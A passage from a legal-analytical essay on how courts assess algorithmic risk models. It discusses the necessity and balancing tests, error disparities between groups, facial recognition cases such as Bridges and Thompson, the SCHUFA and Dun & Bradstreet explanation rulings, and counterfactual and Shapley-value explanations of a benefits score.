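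An interpretable model can also be more intrusive in other ways. A points table that uses nationality, debts and medical bills is easy to read, but it may invade privacy more than a neural network with six harmless inputs. Interpretability does little for the people affected if the agency keeps the model secret, as the Dutch state did with what it called a simple decision tree. It also doesn't guarantee fair results. Amsterdam's Smart Check was interpretable but still wrongly flagged people from some groups more often than others.

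The argument for an interpretable model over an opaque one is strongest when both use the same data, find about the same number of cases and spread their errors in the same way, and when the agency would disclose the interpretable one. The agency then has to explain what it gains by using the opaque one. Neither the Dutch nor the EU court compared the two kinds of model, so their rulings do not settle the matter.

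### How a German court found no milder means

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) decided a necessity dispute in October 2025 without any such testing. In case VI ZR 431/24, a consumer association sued a mobile phone company, which Loschelder's *Übermittlung von Positivdaten an die SCHUFA* (2025) identifies as Vodafone. Until October 2023, the company told the credit-scoring company SCHUFA whenever a customer started or ended a contract with monthly billing, and sent the details needed to identify the customer, such as the name. It did this whether or not anything about the customer was suspicious.

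The GDPR allows a company to process a person's data without consent if the company has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the person's interests do not outweigh it. Processing is unnecessary if the company could reasonably achieve its purpose just as effectively by less intrusive means (BGH, *Zulässigkeit der Übermittlung der Positivdaten durch einen Mobilfunkdiensteanbieter an die SCHUFA*, 2025).

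As evidence, the company described how fraud works. Some fraudsters use false identities, and others sign contracts with several providers within days, perhaps six in a week, to obtain expensive phones. The company said it had used SCHUFA's data to reject many such orders, and it valued its interest in the data at a seven-figure sum each year. The association argued that the company had no right to send data on everyone, but it had not disputed the account of the fraud, and the BGH treated that account as established.

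The court agreed that the company had to prove necessity, then rejected each alternative by reasoning about how fraudsters would behave. Asking for consent would fail because fraudsters would refuse or immediately withdraw it. Data on unpaid bills would usually arrive too late to stop someone signing several contracts in a week, and would not reveal a false identity. Sending data only about suspicious customers would not work as well, because the company needed everyone's data to identify them.

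In its necessity reasoning, the court did not estimate how much fraud any alternative would miss. That omission may be reasonable for consent, since fraudsters would predictably refuse. It is less convincing for unpaid-bill data, which might catch a substantial share of cases. SCHUFA stopped accepting the contract data in October 2023, so the company's fraud losses before and after that date could have provided direct evidence, although other changes might also have affected them. The court did not rely on such a comparison. A claimant in a similar case would have a better chance if they disputed the company's facts and asked for those figures.

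The ruling has limited relevance to risk models. It concerned the transfer of data, and the BGH did not decide how SCHUFA could process that data or use it in credit scores. The defendant was also a private company. The association had suggested selling phones and mobile service under separate contracts and reporting only the phone purchases, but the court answered that necessity has to be judged against the services a company has lawfully chosen to offer, because the EU Charter protects its freedom to conduct a business. A benefits agency cannot rely on that freedom, so a court has more room to ask whether the agency could prevent errors by changing its forms or procedures.

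## Balancing and the measurement of who bears the errors

Even if a court accepts that no less intrusive measure would find the benefits agency's 600 overpaid people, it must still decide at the balancing step whether the harm to the 4,400 people the model wrongly flags is too great. The answer depends on who those people are, what happens to them after they are flagged, and how much of the harm the agency's safeguards prevent.

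An auditor can measure much of this. Of the 4,400, perhaps 4,000 get a letter asking for payslips, 360 get a home visit, and 40 lose their payments for six weeks while an inspector resolves the case. But no audit can establish how many letters are as bad as one stopped payment.

| What the judge weighs | What an auditor can measure | What the judge has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| How many people the model wrongly affects | Wrong flags in a year, with a margin of error | Whether many small intrusions amount to a serious one |
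| Who they are | Error rates by sex, ethnicity, age or disability | Which groups to compare, and how large a gap matters |
| What happens to them | Letters, visits and stopped payments, and how long each lasts | How bad each of these is |
| Safeguards | The share of wrong flags that staff catch, and the days it takes to correct a mistake | Whether the remaining harm is acceptable |
| The gain | Overpaid people found beyond what the comparator would find | What finding them is worth |

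### One model, two groups

The agency's 100,000 recipients might divide into two groups, such as people born abroad and people born in the country.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Overpaid (base rate) | 800 (4%) | 1,200 (1.5%) |
| Flagged | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 240 | 360 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,760 | 2,640 |
| Hit rate | 12% | 12% |
| Recall | 30% | 30% |
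| False positive rate | 9.2% | 3.4% |

The agency can truthfully say that a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups and that the model catches the same share of overpaid people in each. But a claimant from group 1 can point out that the model wrongly flags 1 in 11 correctly paid people in her group, compared with 1 in 30 in group 2. Group 1 makes up a fifth of recipients but 40% of those wrongly flagged.

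This conflict follows from arithmetic. For any group with base rate b, recall r and hit rate h,

false positive rate = r × b/(1 − b) × (1 − h)/h.

The model correctly flags a share r × b of the group, and each correct flag comes with (1 − h)/h wrong ones, or about 7.3 at a hit rate of 12%. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group that is wrongly flagged. Dividing that by 1 − b, the share that could be wrongly flagged, gives the false positive rate. If r and h are the same in both groups, only b/(1 − b) can differ, and it is 0.042 in group 1 and 0.015 in group 2. The false positive rate is therefore 2.7 times as high in group 1. As long as the base rates differ, no developer can make r, h and the false positive rate all equal across the groups, unless every flag is correct or the model finds nobody.

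The agency could equalise the false positive rates by raising the threshold for group 1 alone. Suppose it then flags 760 people in that group, 117 of them correctly. The hit rate in group 1 rises to about 15%, but recall falls to about 15%, so an overpaid person in group 2 is now twice as likely to be caught as one in group 1. Separate thresholds also treat people differently because of their group, which discrimination law may forbid.

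The base rates may be wrong if inspectors have checked one group more often, as in the North and South districts. To estimate a 4% base rate to within one percentage point, the agency would need about 1,500 random checks in that group.

Human review can make errors more unequal between groups. Suppose caseworkers check every flag before anyone contacts the recipient, and they clear 70% of the wrong flags in group 2 but only 50% in group 1. That leaves 792 people wrongly investigated in group 2 and 880 in group 1. The risk for a correctly paid person falls in both groups, but it is now 4.6 times as high in group 1 as in group 2, up from 2.7. An agency that relies on human review as a safeguard should therefore measure errors after the review as well as before it.

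### What a court has to settle before it uses a fairness figure

Different measures matter to different people. A correctly paid recipient cares about the false positive rate because it shows how likely she is to be investigated. An inspector cares more about the hit rate, which determines how much suspicion a flag justifies. Recall matters to anyone who thinks rule-breakers should be equally likely to get caught, whatever group they belong to.

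The false positive rate is usually the most relevant of the three, because proportionality review protects people whose rights the state limits, and most of the people flagged here did nothing wrong. The hit rate also matters in balancing. If it were 12% in one group and 4% in the other, the agency would be intruding on the second group for a third of the gain per person flagged.

The judge also has to choose which event to count, because a model might flag two groups at similar rates while one of them receives most of the home visits. The choice of groups matters too, because comparing men with women and then Black people with white people can miss a problem that affects only Black women.

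A court that compares false positive rates only by their ratio will treat large and small gaps alike. Rates of 9.2% and 3.4% differ by a factor of 2.7, and so do rates of 0.092% and 0.034%, but the first difference is 580 people in every 10,000 and the second is about 6.

A higher base rate may help justify a gap, but it is not enough on its own. The 1,760 people wrongly flagged in group 1 were paid correctly, and overpayments to others in their group are no reason for them to bear more of the burden. If another model would narrow the gap with only minor drawbacks, the agency already has a problem at the necessity step.

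### Bridges and the two missing facts

The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) is the leading British case on this kind of evidence. It concerned live facial recognition, in which cameras film passers-by and software compares each face with a watchlist. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. A police officer then compares the two images and decides whether to act.

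South Wales Police used the system on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces in the first two years. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had filmed him twice in Cardiff. On a shopping street in December 2017, the software produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and police made two arrests. At a defence exhibition the following March, it produced one alert, which was correct.

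Bridges won on the issue of lawful basis because the force's policies left officers too free to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The court therefore did not need to consider proportionality, but did so because it had heard full argument. The parties disagreed only about fair balance. Bridges's lawyers made no submissions on whether a less intrusive measure was available, so the judgment is not authority on that point.

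Bridges's lawyers argued that the lower court should have weighed the effect on everyone the cameras scanned. The judges replied that this may be right when someone challenges a general measure, such as a policy, but that Bridges had complained about two occasions when the police used the technology on him. They added that the effect on each of the others was as negligible as the effect on him, and that the balancing was "not a question of simple multiplication", so a slight impact does not become weightier because many people share it.

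That reasoning is persuasive for a scan that takes a fraction of a second and leaves no biometric record. It applies poorly to a benefits model, where a wrong flag can lead to a home visit. A claimant who wants the court to count all 4,400 wrong flags should challenge the agency's policy and not just her own flag.

Bridges also won under the public sector equality duty, which is separate from proportionality. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Without alleging that the software was biased, Bridges argued that the force had never taken reasonable steps to find out, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

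One of the force's two pieces of evidence was an officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. Of the alerts for men, 66% were false (124 of 188), compared with 82% of the alerts for women (84 of 102). About 98% of the people in both the true and the false alerts were white. The officer concluded that he had seen no bias.

The court rejected this because nobody knew the sex or ethnicity of the people who had walked past without triggering an alert. Without that information, the force could calculate each group's hit rate but not its false positive rate, and the benefits example shows that groups with equal hit rates can have very unequal false positive rates. The information did not exist because the force immediately deleted the data of unmatched people to protect their privacy. The court accepted this, but said the software might still have a built-in bias that needed testing.

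The officer's figures had other weaknesses. Only about five of the 290 alerts concerned people who were not white, far too few to draw any conclusions about them. The gap between men and women looks too large to be chance, but a number of the false alerts for women came mainly from two watchlist faces so generic that many passers-by resembled them. Those alerts are not independent observations, so the margin of error is wider than the usual formula gives.

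The other evidence concerned the training data. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who testified for Bridges, explained that a system trained on too few faces from one group may make more errors on that group. The force apparently did not know what its software had been trained on. An employee of the supplier stated that the training set had roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but said that its precise make-up, size and sources were commercially sensitive. Jain answered that this was not enough to rule out bias. The judges did not decide who was right. They held that the supplier's secrecy might be understandable, but that the force could not delegate its duty and the secrecy did not help the force meet it.

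Having an officer check every match did not satisfy the duty either. The duty concerns what an authority finds out, and people also make mistakes when they identify strangers.

Testing the software's behaviour would probably have served the force better than obtaining the training data. A model trained on balanced data can still have error rates that differ between groups, and a test on known faces measures those errors directly. However, meeting the equality duty under the ruling does not settle whether the system is proportionate. A force that tests its software thoroughly and finds a large disparity may satisfy the duty, but it has also produced the evidence a claimant needs to argue that the system is disproportionate.

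### What the court had in 2026

The judges in the next major challenge to live facial recognition had almost no evidence about its errors. In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge misidentified Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, as his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson, asked him to prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on the technology.

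The claimants lost in April 2026, when the High Court held in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026) that the policy gave clear enough rules on why, where and against whom officers may use the cameras. The claimants had not challenged the policy's proportionality or relied on the equality duty. The court refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy covered and how effective the technology was, because the reports would not help it decide whether the policy was clear.

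The claimants suggested that police might use the cameras disproportionately in areas where many ethnic minority people live. The judges were not persuaded, calling the point "no more than faintly asserted". *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) treats that phrase as a sign of a missed opportunity. *AI and Policing*, a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon, whose members include lawyers for the police in the case, predicts that discrimination will be a promising basis for future claims supported by proper evidence.

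Thompson's experience shows that false matches happen and can be unpleasant, but one case cannot establish how often they happen. The two judgments therefore leave open how large a gap in false alerts would make the technology disproportionate. Thompson has said he intends to appeal. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legislation and an independent watchdog.

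### Two tests of the same software

The kind of error evidence the court called for in Bridges now exists, although the test results conflict. Essex Police commissioned two studies of its facial recognition software, made by Corsight, and paused its use of the cameras after receiving the first.

That study, by the University of Cambridge, sent 188 paid actors past the force's cameras. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people on the watchlist than people of other ethnicities. The system produced six false positives.

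The other test is the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). It used footage from 2022, when 401 recruits, mostly from acting agencies, were each asked to walk past police cameras in London ten times. The recruits had stated their own sex and ethnicity. This design solves the problem in *Bridges* because the testers knew who had passed the cameras without an alert.

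At a threshold of 55, which Essex uses, the software recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men when their photographs were on the watchlist. The laboratory called the variation between groups not statistically significant. But there were only 51 Black men and 86 white men. Counting each man as one observation, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.94 × 0.06/51 + 0.86 × 0.14/86) ≈ 0.05,

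so the 95% range runs from a rate 2 points lower for Black men to one 18 points higher. Repeated walks by the same man add some information and would narrow this a little. The result is compatible with no difference, but also with the kind of difference the Cambridge study found. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says the force has not favoured either report, yet it concludes that a threshold of 55 is equitable.

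The studies also differ on how well the system works. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the Cambridge study found recall of 50.7% at the same threshold, while the National Physical Laboratory found 89%. The laboratory's results varied with place and date, but only between 84% and 93%, so that variation alone cannot explain the gap. A court weighing the benefit of the cameras in Essex has reason to prefer the figure measured there.

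False alerts matter more to innocent passers-by, but there is less evidence about them. The laboratory estimated one false alert per 5,700 passers-by with a watchlist of 18,000 images, or about 18 in a crowd of 100,000. At a threshold of 55, only three recruits (an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man) had a false alert, which the laboratory said was too few to compare groups. At a threshold of 50, there were more false alerts, and the differences between groups were statistically significant. With 18,000 images, the rate for the worst-affected group also exceeded the limit of 1 in 1,000 suggested in police guidance, so the laboratory judged the system not equitable at that setting.

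Essex Police says neither study found evidence that the software disproportionately misidentifies people. The laboratory did find such evidence at a threshold of 50. It found none at 55, but only three people were affected, so it could hardly have detected a disparity. The six false positives in the Cambridge study are also too few to compare groups. The better argument for the threshold of 55 is that false alerts are rare for everyone, which a judge could accept without believing that error rates are equal across groups.

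It is less clear how a court should treat the higher recognition rate for Black people on the watchlist. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the Cambridge study, told Computer Weekly that offenders who pass the cameras are more likely to be identified if they are Black. A wanted man has little ground to complain that police correctly recognised him, but he might complain that they enforce the law more strictly against people of his ethnicity. A larger sample would not settle whether that counts as a harm, because that is a legal and moral judgment.

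### Small groups and missing traits

Because errors were scarce, the National Physical Laboratory made them more common by running the software against 180,000 images, about ten times as many as in its larger operational scenario. It then divided the resulting false alert rate by ten. This gives a usable estimate of the overall rate, but it doesn't make a comparison between groups reliable when only three people are affected.

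Auditors who find no errors should still report a range for the true error rate. If nobody in a random sample of n people suffers an error, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. No recruit had a false alert at thresholds of 61 and above. But because only 51 of the recruits were Black men, up to 6% of such men could still have a false alert over ten walks against the full 180,000 images, or perhaps 0.6% with 18,000. Auditors can also pool several years of data, if the model and threshold stayed the same, or merge small groups, though merging can hide a problem in one of them.

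Auditors often have no record of people's demographic traits. Essex Police, for example, does not routinely collect demographic data on its watchlists, although the make-up of a watchlist can affect which groups get false alerts. Auditors can avoid this problem for facial recognition cameras by testing them on recruited volunteers, but this doesn't work for a benefits model, because a volunteer has no real claim for inspectors to check.

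An audit of Dutch student grants used official statistics instead. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and from 2012 to 2023 the agency that pays it, DUO, used a risk profile to help choose whose address to check. The profile gave points for type of education, age and the distance between the student's address and the parents'. It did not use ethnicity. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, later examined the scores of more than 250,000 students, using aggregate figures on migration background from the national statistics office. This let the auditors compare groups without learning any student's origin.

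Students with a non-European migration background received higher risk scores than students of Dutch origin. The profile gave more points to students in vocational education and to those living near their parents, and both were more common among students with that background. The Dutch government apologised in 2024 and set aside €61 million for compensation. Unequal scores alone do not establish that false positive rates were unequal. Auditors also need the results of random checks in each group.

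The auditors also tested a method that needs no data on ethnicity. An algorithm sorts students into clusters with similar recorded characteristics and identifies clusters with unusually high scores. The disparities it found matched the known ones. But discrimination law does not protect young vocational students who live near their parents as a group, so a claimant would still need evidence of who is in the cluster.

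An agency can also guess the trait from names or postcodes, but this tends to make gaps look smaller. If guessing put a random 10% of each group in the benefits example into the wrong group, the measured false positive rates would be 7.3% and 3.5%, instead of the true 9.2% and 3.4%. An agency that reports a small gap based on guessed ethnicity should therefore also report how often the guesses are wrong, which it can estimate by asking a sample of recipients their ethnicity.

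## Explaining one decision to the person and the judge

A model's error rates do not show whether it wrongly flagged a particular person. Suppose the benefits agency automatically suspends a woman's payments because her risk score is 70 and the threshold is 45. An inspector will look at her file in about six weeks. Three entries in the file produced the score: her declared earnings are €215 a month lower than her tax records show, she has moved house twice in a year, and the population register lists a second adult at her address, although she claims benefits as a single person.

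She needs an explanation partly to check the facts. The second adult is a former tenant who left last year without telling the town hall. She could prove this in a day, but only if she knows that the entry counted against her. An explanation also lets her contest the result when the facts are correct. She did move twice, because two landlords in a row sold the flats she rented, and she can argue that this is no sign of overpayment.

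If she sues, the judge has to decide whether the agency applied a lawful rule to her. Suppose the statute allows a suspension when there are signs of undeclared income or an undeclared partner, but does not mention moving house. The judge then needs to know whether her moves counted toward the suspension, and whether the agency would have suspended her payments without them.

### What the EU court requires

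Under Article 15 of the EU's GDPR, a person subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects already has a right to some of this information, namely "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading judgment on that phrase is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22).

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. Yet Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score that suggested very good credit. It also told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was inadequate. The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet supplied nothing more, and the Vienna enforcement authority decided that it had done enough.

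CK challenged that decision in a Vienna court, which would have had to specify what the company must hand over. The court appointed an expert, who said the company should disclose CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

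The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" concisely and clearly, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The court reasoned that the explanation is meant to help people use their GDPR right to contest an automated decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

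CK could have received the whole formula and still not known what to argue. The court said that neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, since neither would be concise and intelligible. It added that complexity does not relieve a company of the duty to explain, so a company with a complex model has to find a simpler way to explain it.

The court also suggested one explanation that might be sufficient, but left that assessment to the national judge. The company could tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For the benefit recipient, this could be a letter saying that without the second registration, her score would have been 40 and her payments would have continued.

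A separate part of Article 15 gives people access to the personal data an organisation holds on them, so they can check whether it is correct. The recipient should ask for both her data and an explanation of the decision. A list of her data would include the former tenant but might not show that the entry mattered, while an explanation might mention "household composition" without naming the tenant.

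If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow a state to decide the outcome in advance in this way.

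The Vienna court had also asked whether a judge could use the confidential material to check that the explanation was accurate. The EU court addressed only how to weigh the interests. But if a company describes a different procedure from the one it "actually applied", a judge who has the formula is well placed to detect the discrepancy.

### The SCHUFA judgments of October 2026

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) applied this ruling on 21 October 2026 in four cases against the credit-scoring company SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the higher regional court in Dresden has to hear the cases again, but the reasoning is much less favourable to SCHUFA than the outcome. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the reasoning is almost word for word the same in all four judgments.

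*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the facts of the first case. In October 2023, SCHUFA sent a man a table of his scores that it had given to business customers over the previous year. For each score, the table showed the probability that he would meet his obligations and a rating for each type of data, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history. The probabilities sent to one bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain the difference.

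The Dresden court had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that influenced the man's score "most strongly" and to explain the score's *Aussagekraft*, roughly its predictive value. The court considered it irrelevant whether any score had harmed him. The BGH disagreed, holding that calculating the score was an automated decision but that he could claim an explanation only if another business had relied heavily on the score in deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract with him. He may therefore have no right to an explanation of his "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only for the person's own information and sends to nobody else.

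Where a score did have such an effect, the BGH considered the 2023 letter inadequate. Listing data types with ratings between "++" and "–" is not enough. SCHUFA has to explain the criteria behind each rating and how it weighs the data types against each other. It also has to address obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores. It does not have to supply a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation.

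The BGH rejected SCHUFA's general argument that such explanations would reveal a trade secret. Even a genuine trade secret is not absolutely protected, so a court or supervisory authority must weigh it against the person's interest. In 2014, before the GDPR, the BGH had allowed SCHUFA to keep its weightings secret. A lower court, LG Bayreuth (2025), had already moved away from that position by requiring a credit bureau to explain which inputs affected a score, how, and with what weight.

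The BGH also made it easier to prove that a score mattered. A claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a business and that, around the same time, the business or an affiliate made an unfavourable decision about a contract. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. Banks' legal duty to assess credit themselves does not defeat the presumption, because it does not show how much weight the score has in practice.

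Six higher regional courts had demanded more from claimants. One, OLG Nürnberg (2025), had left the burden entirely on the claimant, reasoning that the credit bureau cannot see how its customers make decisions either. The BGH drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, because the right may be worthless in practice if the relevant information is split among three parties and the claimant has to prove everything. Three weeks before the judgments, Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, had criticised German civil courts for mostly carrying on as before despite the EU rulings.

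The BGH also found "most strongly" and *Aussagekraft* too vague, and the claimants now have to reword those requests. The final ruling in CK's case had a similar problem because it did not specify what the company had to hand over. A court that wants an enforceable order should name the score, its date and the items it wants explained. For the benefit recipient, the order could require the agency to state the value it used for each indicator on the day of the suspension and the points each one added.

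### When the right begins

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, also requires an actual decision with an actual effect. In April 2021, a man asked a credit bureau for the data it held on him. A lower court found that a mail-order company had looked up his score in 2019 and that a poor score could lead such a company to automatically refuse payment by instalments or invoice. That court upheld the data protection authority's order to explain the score, because the credit bureau's customers treated its scores as decisive. On 11 June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside because the lower court had made no findings about a specific decision affecting the man, and the possibility of harm was not enough.

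The German presumption might not have helped him. It covers the link between a score and a refusal, but the claimant still has to show that there was a refusal. The Austrian lower court had established only that the company looked up his score.

In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) welcomes the presumption but objects that the BGH has turned a right to control one's own data into a tool for limiting damage afterwards, because people learn how a score works only once they have lost the loan or the flat. This objection is stronger against a public body that flags people in secret. A refused borrower at least knows about the refusal, whereas the Dutch authorities did not have to tell people about the SyRI risk reports on them.

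Under Article 13 of the GDPR, an organisation that collects data from people must also tell them, without being asked, about solely automated decisions with significant effects and the logic involved. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority applied this rule to Uber in an investigation that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber automatically deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and the drivers lost their Uber income while they were locked out.

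The authority found that the automated decisions were unlawful and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. These are separate breaches, so a clear explanation would not have made the deactivations lawful. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

### How far these duties carry over

These duties come from data protection law, and complying with them does not make a measure proportionate. The benefits agency could explain the suspension perfectly and still lose in court because six weeks without income is too harsh a response to a score of 70.

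A person who does not know the reasons for a decision cannot contest it effectively, whether a phone company or a benefits agency made it, so the reasoning behind the duty to explain applies to both. In its earlier ruling on passenger records, the EU court reached a similar conclusion from the right to an effective remedy. The procedure for handling secrets also applies to both, because the court based it on earlier case law about disclosing evidence in litigation, which it tied to the same right.

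The conditions for claiming an explanation should not carry over to proportionality review. The right in Article 15 applies only to solely automated decisions, so an agency might try to avoid it by having an inspector glance at each file before the suspension. In proportionality review, the agency has to justify limiting the recipient's rights whether or not an inspector was involved. Someone who challenges a whole system should not have to show prior harm either. The court in The Hague examined the SyRI legislation without first asking whether a risk report had harmed any of the claimants.

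The German presumption could help in proportionality cases, where a claimant must first show that a model affected her. If an agency scored her on Monday and suspended her payments on Thursday, a judge could presume that the score was the reason. It is even fairer to expect the agency to prove otherwise here, because it normally holds both the score and the record of the decision. In the SCHUFA cases, that information was more divided.

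Data protection law also gives a person too little information for a court's purposes. The BGH held that the GDPR's right of access does not extend to a score's predictive value, because information about a model's scientific soundness falls outside that right. A judge needs that information to assess suitability. Germany's new scoring provision took effect on 20 November 2026, but it cannot settle what evidence a constitutional or human rights court may demand.

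A judge may also need more detail than the person does. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out a bare formula as an explanation because an ordinary person could not use it, but a court with an expert can. The Vienna expert's list is a good model for what the court's expert should receive.

### Reading the rule directly

If a model is simple enough, the best explanation of a decision is the rule itself. The benefits agency's model might be the following points table.

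| Indicator | Points | The recipient's file |
|---|---|---|
| Declared earnings more than €200 a month below the tax records | 30 | €215 below |
| Two or more moves in a year | 10 | Two moves |
| Another adult registered at a single claimant's address | 20 | One adult |
| Another adult and two or more moves together | 10 extra | Both |
| Total | | 70 |

The recipient can check each entry and will notice the former tenant at once. The judge can redo the sum and compare each row with the statute. These checks show whether the agency applied a lawful rule and applied it correctly. Here, 20 of the 70 points depend on her moves, which the statute does not mention.

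A judge could read Amsterdam's Smart Check in much the same way, although some of its 15 inputs would need a graph instead of a single number. The method stops being practical as the number of inputs grows. SCHUFA's older system used more than 250 criteria for its six industry scores, according to slides by Blasek (2025). Few people could follow a table with 250 rows, even if every row were clear. In spring 2026 SCHUFA began introducing a score with twelve criteria, though Hubrig is sceptical of its transparency.

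### Changing the inputs

A *counterfactual explanation* states which change in the inputs would have changed the output. To find one, a program alters the recipient's file, runs the model again, and looks for the smallest change that brings her score below the threshold. If x is her file, f(x) its score and t the threshold, the program looks for the altered file x′ that

minimises d(x, x′) while f(x′) < t.

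The function d measures how different two files are. As in Stewart's query tests, the program only needs to run the model, not read it.

| Change to the recipient's file | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No second adult registered | 40 | Payments continue |
| Earnings gap €15 smaller | 40 | Payments continue |
| No moves | 50 | Payments stop |

This shows whether a disputed fact or factor changed the decision. The agency would not have suspended her payments if its records had been correct, so the false registration changed the decision. The moves did not, because she would have scored 50 without them. Legal systems differ on whether an irrelevant factor makes a decision unlawful when the result would have been the same without it.

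Someone must decide how to compare €15 of earnings with one entry in the population register before the program can identify one change as the smallest. An agency that reported only the earnings change would be truthful, but the recipient would not learn about the former tenant. A court can avoid this by asking for every entry that would have reversed the result if it alone had been different.

The right set of changes also depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to qualify for a loan next year needs to know which changes she can make, such as paying off a debt, and developers often restrict the search to those. In court, facts that a person cannot change may matter more, such as the graduation year in Stewart's hiring example.

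A few counterfactuals reveal little about a model's weights, which makes them attractive to a judge who has to protect a genuine trade secret. This protection weakens as the number of counterfactuals grows. The three indicators in the points table can combine in only eight ways, so eight test files would reveal every score the table can produce.

### Dividing up the score

*Feature attribution* gives each input a share of the model's output. The most common approach uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. Here the members are the inputs and the gains are the model's output.

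The calculation needs a reference file, such as that of a recipient with no earnings gap, no recent moves and no second adult, who scores 0. A program replaces the entries in that file with the claimant's, one at a time, and records how many points each replacement adds. That number can depend on the order. Adding the second adult before the moves adds 20 points, but adding the second adult after them adds 30, because the combination triggers the extra 10. The program therefore averages each entry's points over every possible order.

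Three inputs can be added in six orders. The second adult comes before the moves in three orders and after them in the other three, so its share is the average of its two contributions, 25 points. The moves add either 10 or 20, an average of 15, and the earnings gap always adds 30. The shares sum to 70, the difference between her score and the reference score.

In symbols, the share of input i is

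φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not include i. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the claimant's values and the rest have the reference values, so the second bracket is the change in score when input i also takes the claimant's value. For the second adult, the four possible sets give 20 × 1/3 + 20 × 1/6 + 30 × 1/6 + 30 × 1/3 = 25.

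The number of sets doubles with each added input, so a model with 60 inputs has more than a billion billion sets. Programs therefore usually estimate the shares from a sample of orders, although faster exact methods exist for some kinds of model, including decision trees.

Attribution measures how much each input counted towards the score. A Canadian court reviewing a single official decision under *Doré* might want to know this, because it asks whether the decision struck a proportionate balance. But an input can account for a large share of the score without changing the result. The recipient's moves account for 15 of her points, yet the agency would have suspended her payments even without them.

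The method also partly meets the BGH's demand that SCHUFA explain how it weighs its data types. SCHUFA could treat each data type as a single input, reducing more than 250 criteria to about six shares that a person can read. But these shares would describe only one person's score, and SCHUFA would still have to explain the criteria behind each rating.

The shares depend on the reference file, so a court should ask whom the agency is comparing the benefit recipient with. Suppose the agency chooses a typical claimant under 25, who has also moved twice and scores 10. The recipient's moves now get a share of 0, and the second adult gets 30. This attribution and the earlier one are both correct, but this one would not show the judge that a factor outside the statute had raised her score.

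A person's own earlier file can also serve as the reference, which would help with the unexplained differences in the SCHUFA letter. If the recipient scored 30 in March, all from the earnings gap, and 70 in June, the moves account for 15 of the 40 additional points and the second adult for 25. This works only if the agency used the same model on both dates. If it changed the points in May, it has to score the March file with the new table to see how much of the increase came from the new points.

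## Checking that an explanation is true to the model

The benefits agency has to decide which of the recipient's results to explain before it can divide that result up. If it explains her score of 70, her two moves account for 15 points. If it explains the suspension, coded as 1 for a score of at least 45 and 0 otherwise, the same Shapley calculation gives half to the earnings gap, half to the second adult and nothing to the moves, because the moves never take her score across the threshold, whatever order the program adds the entries in.

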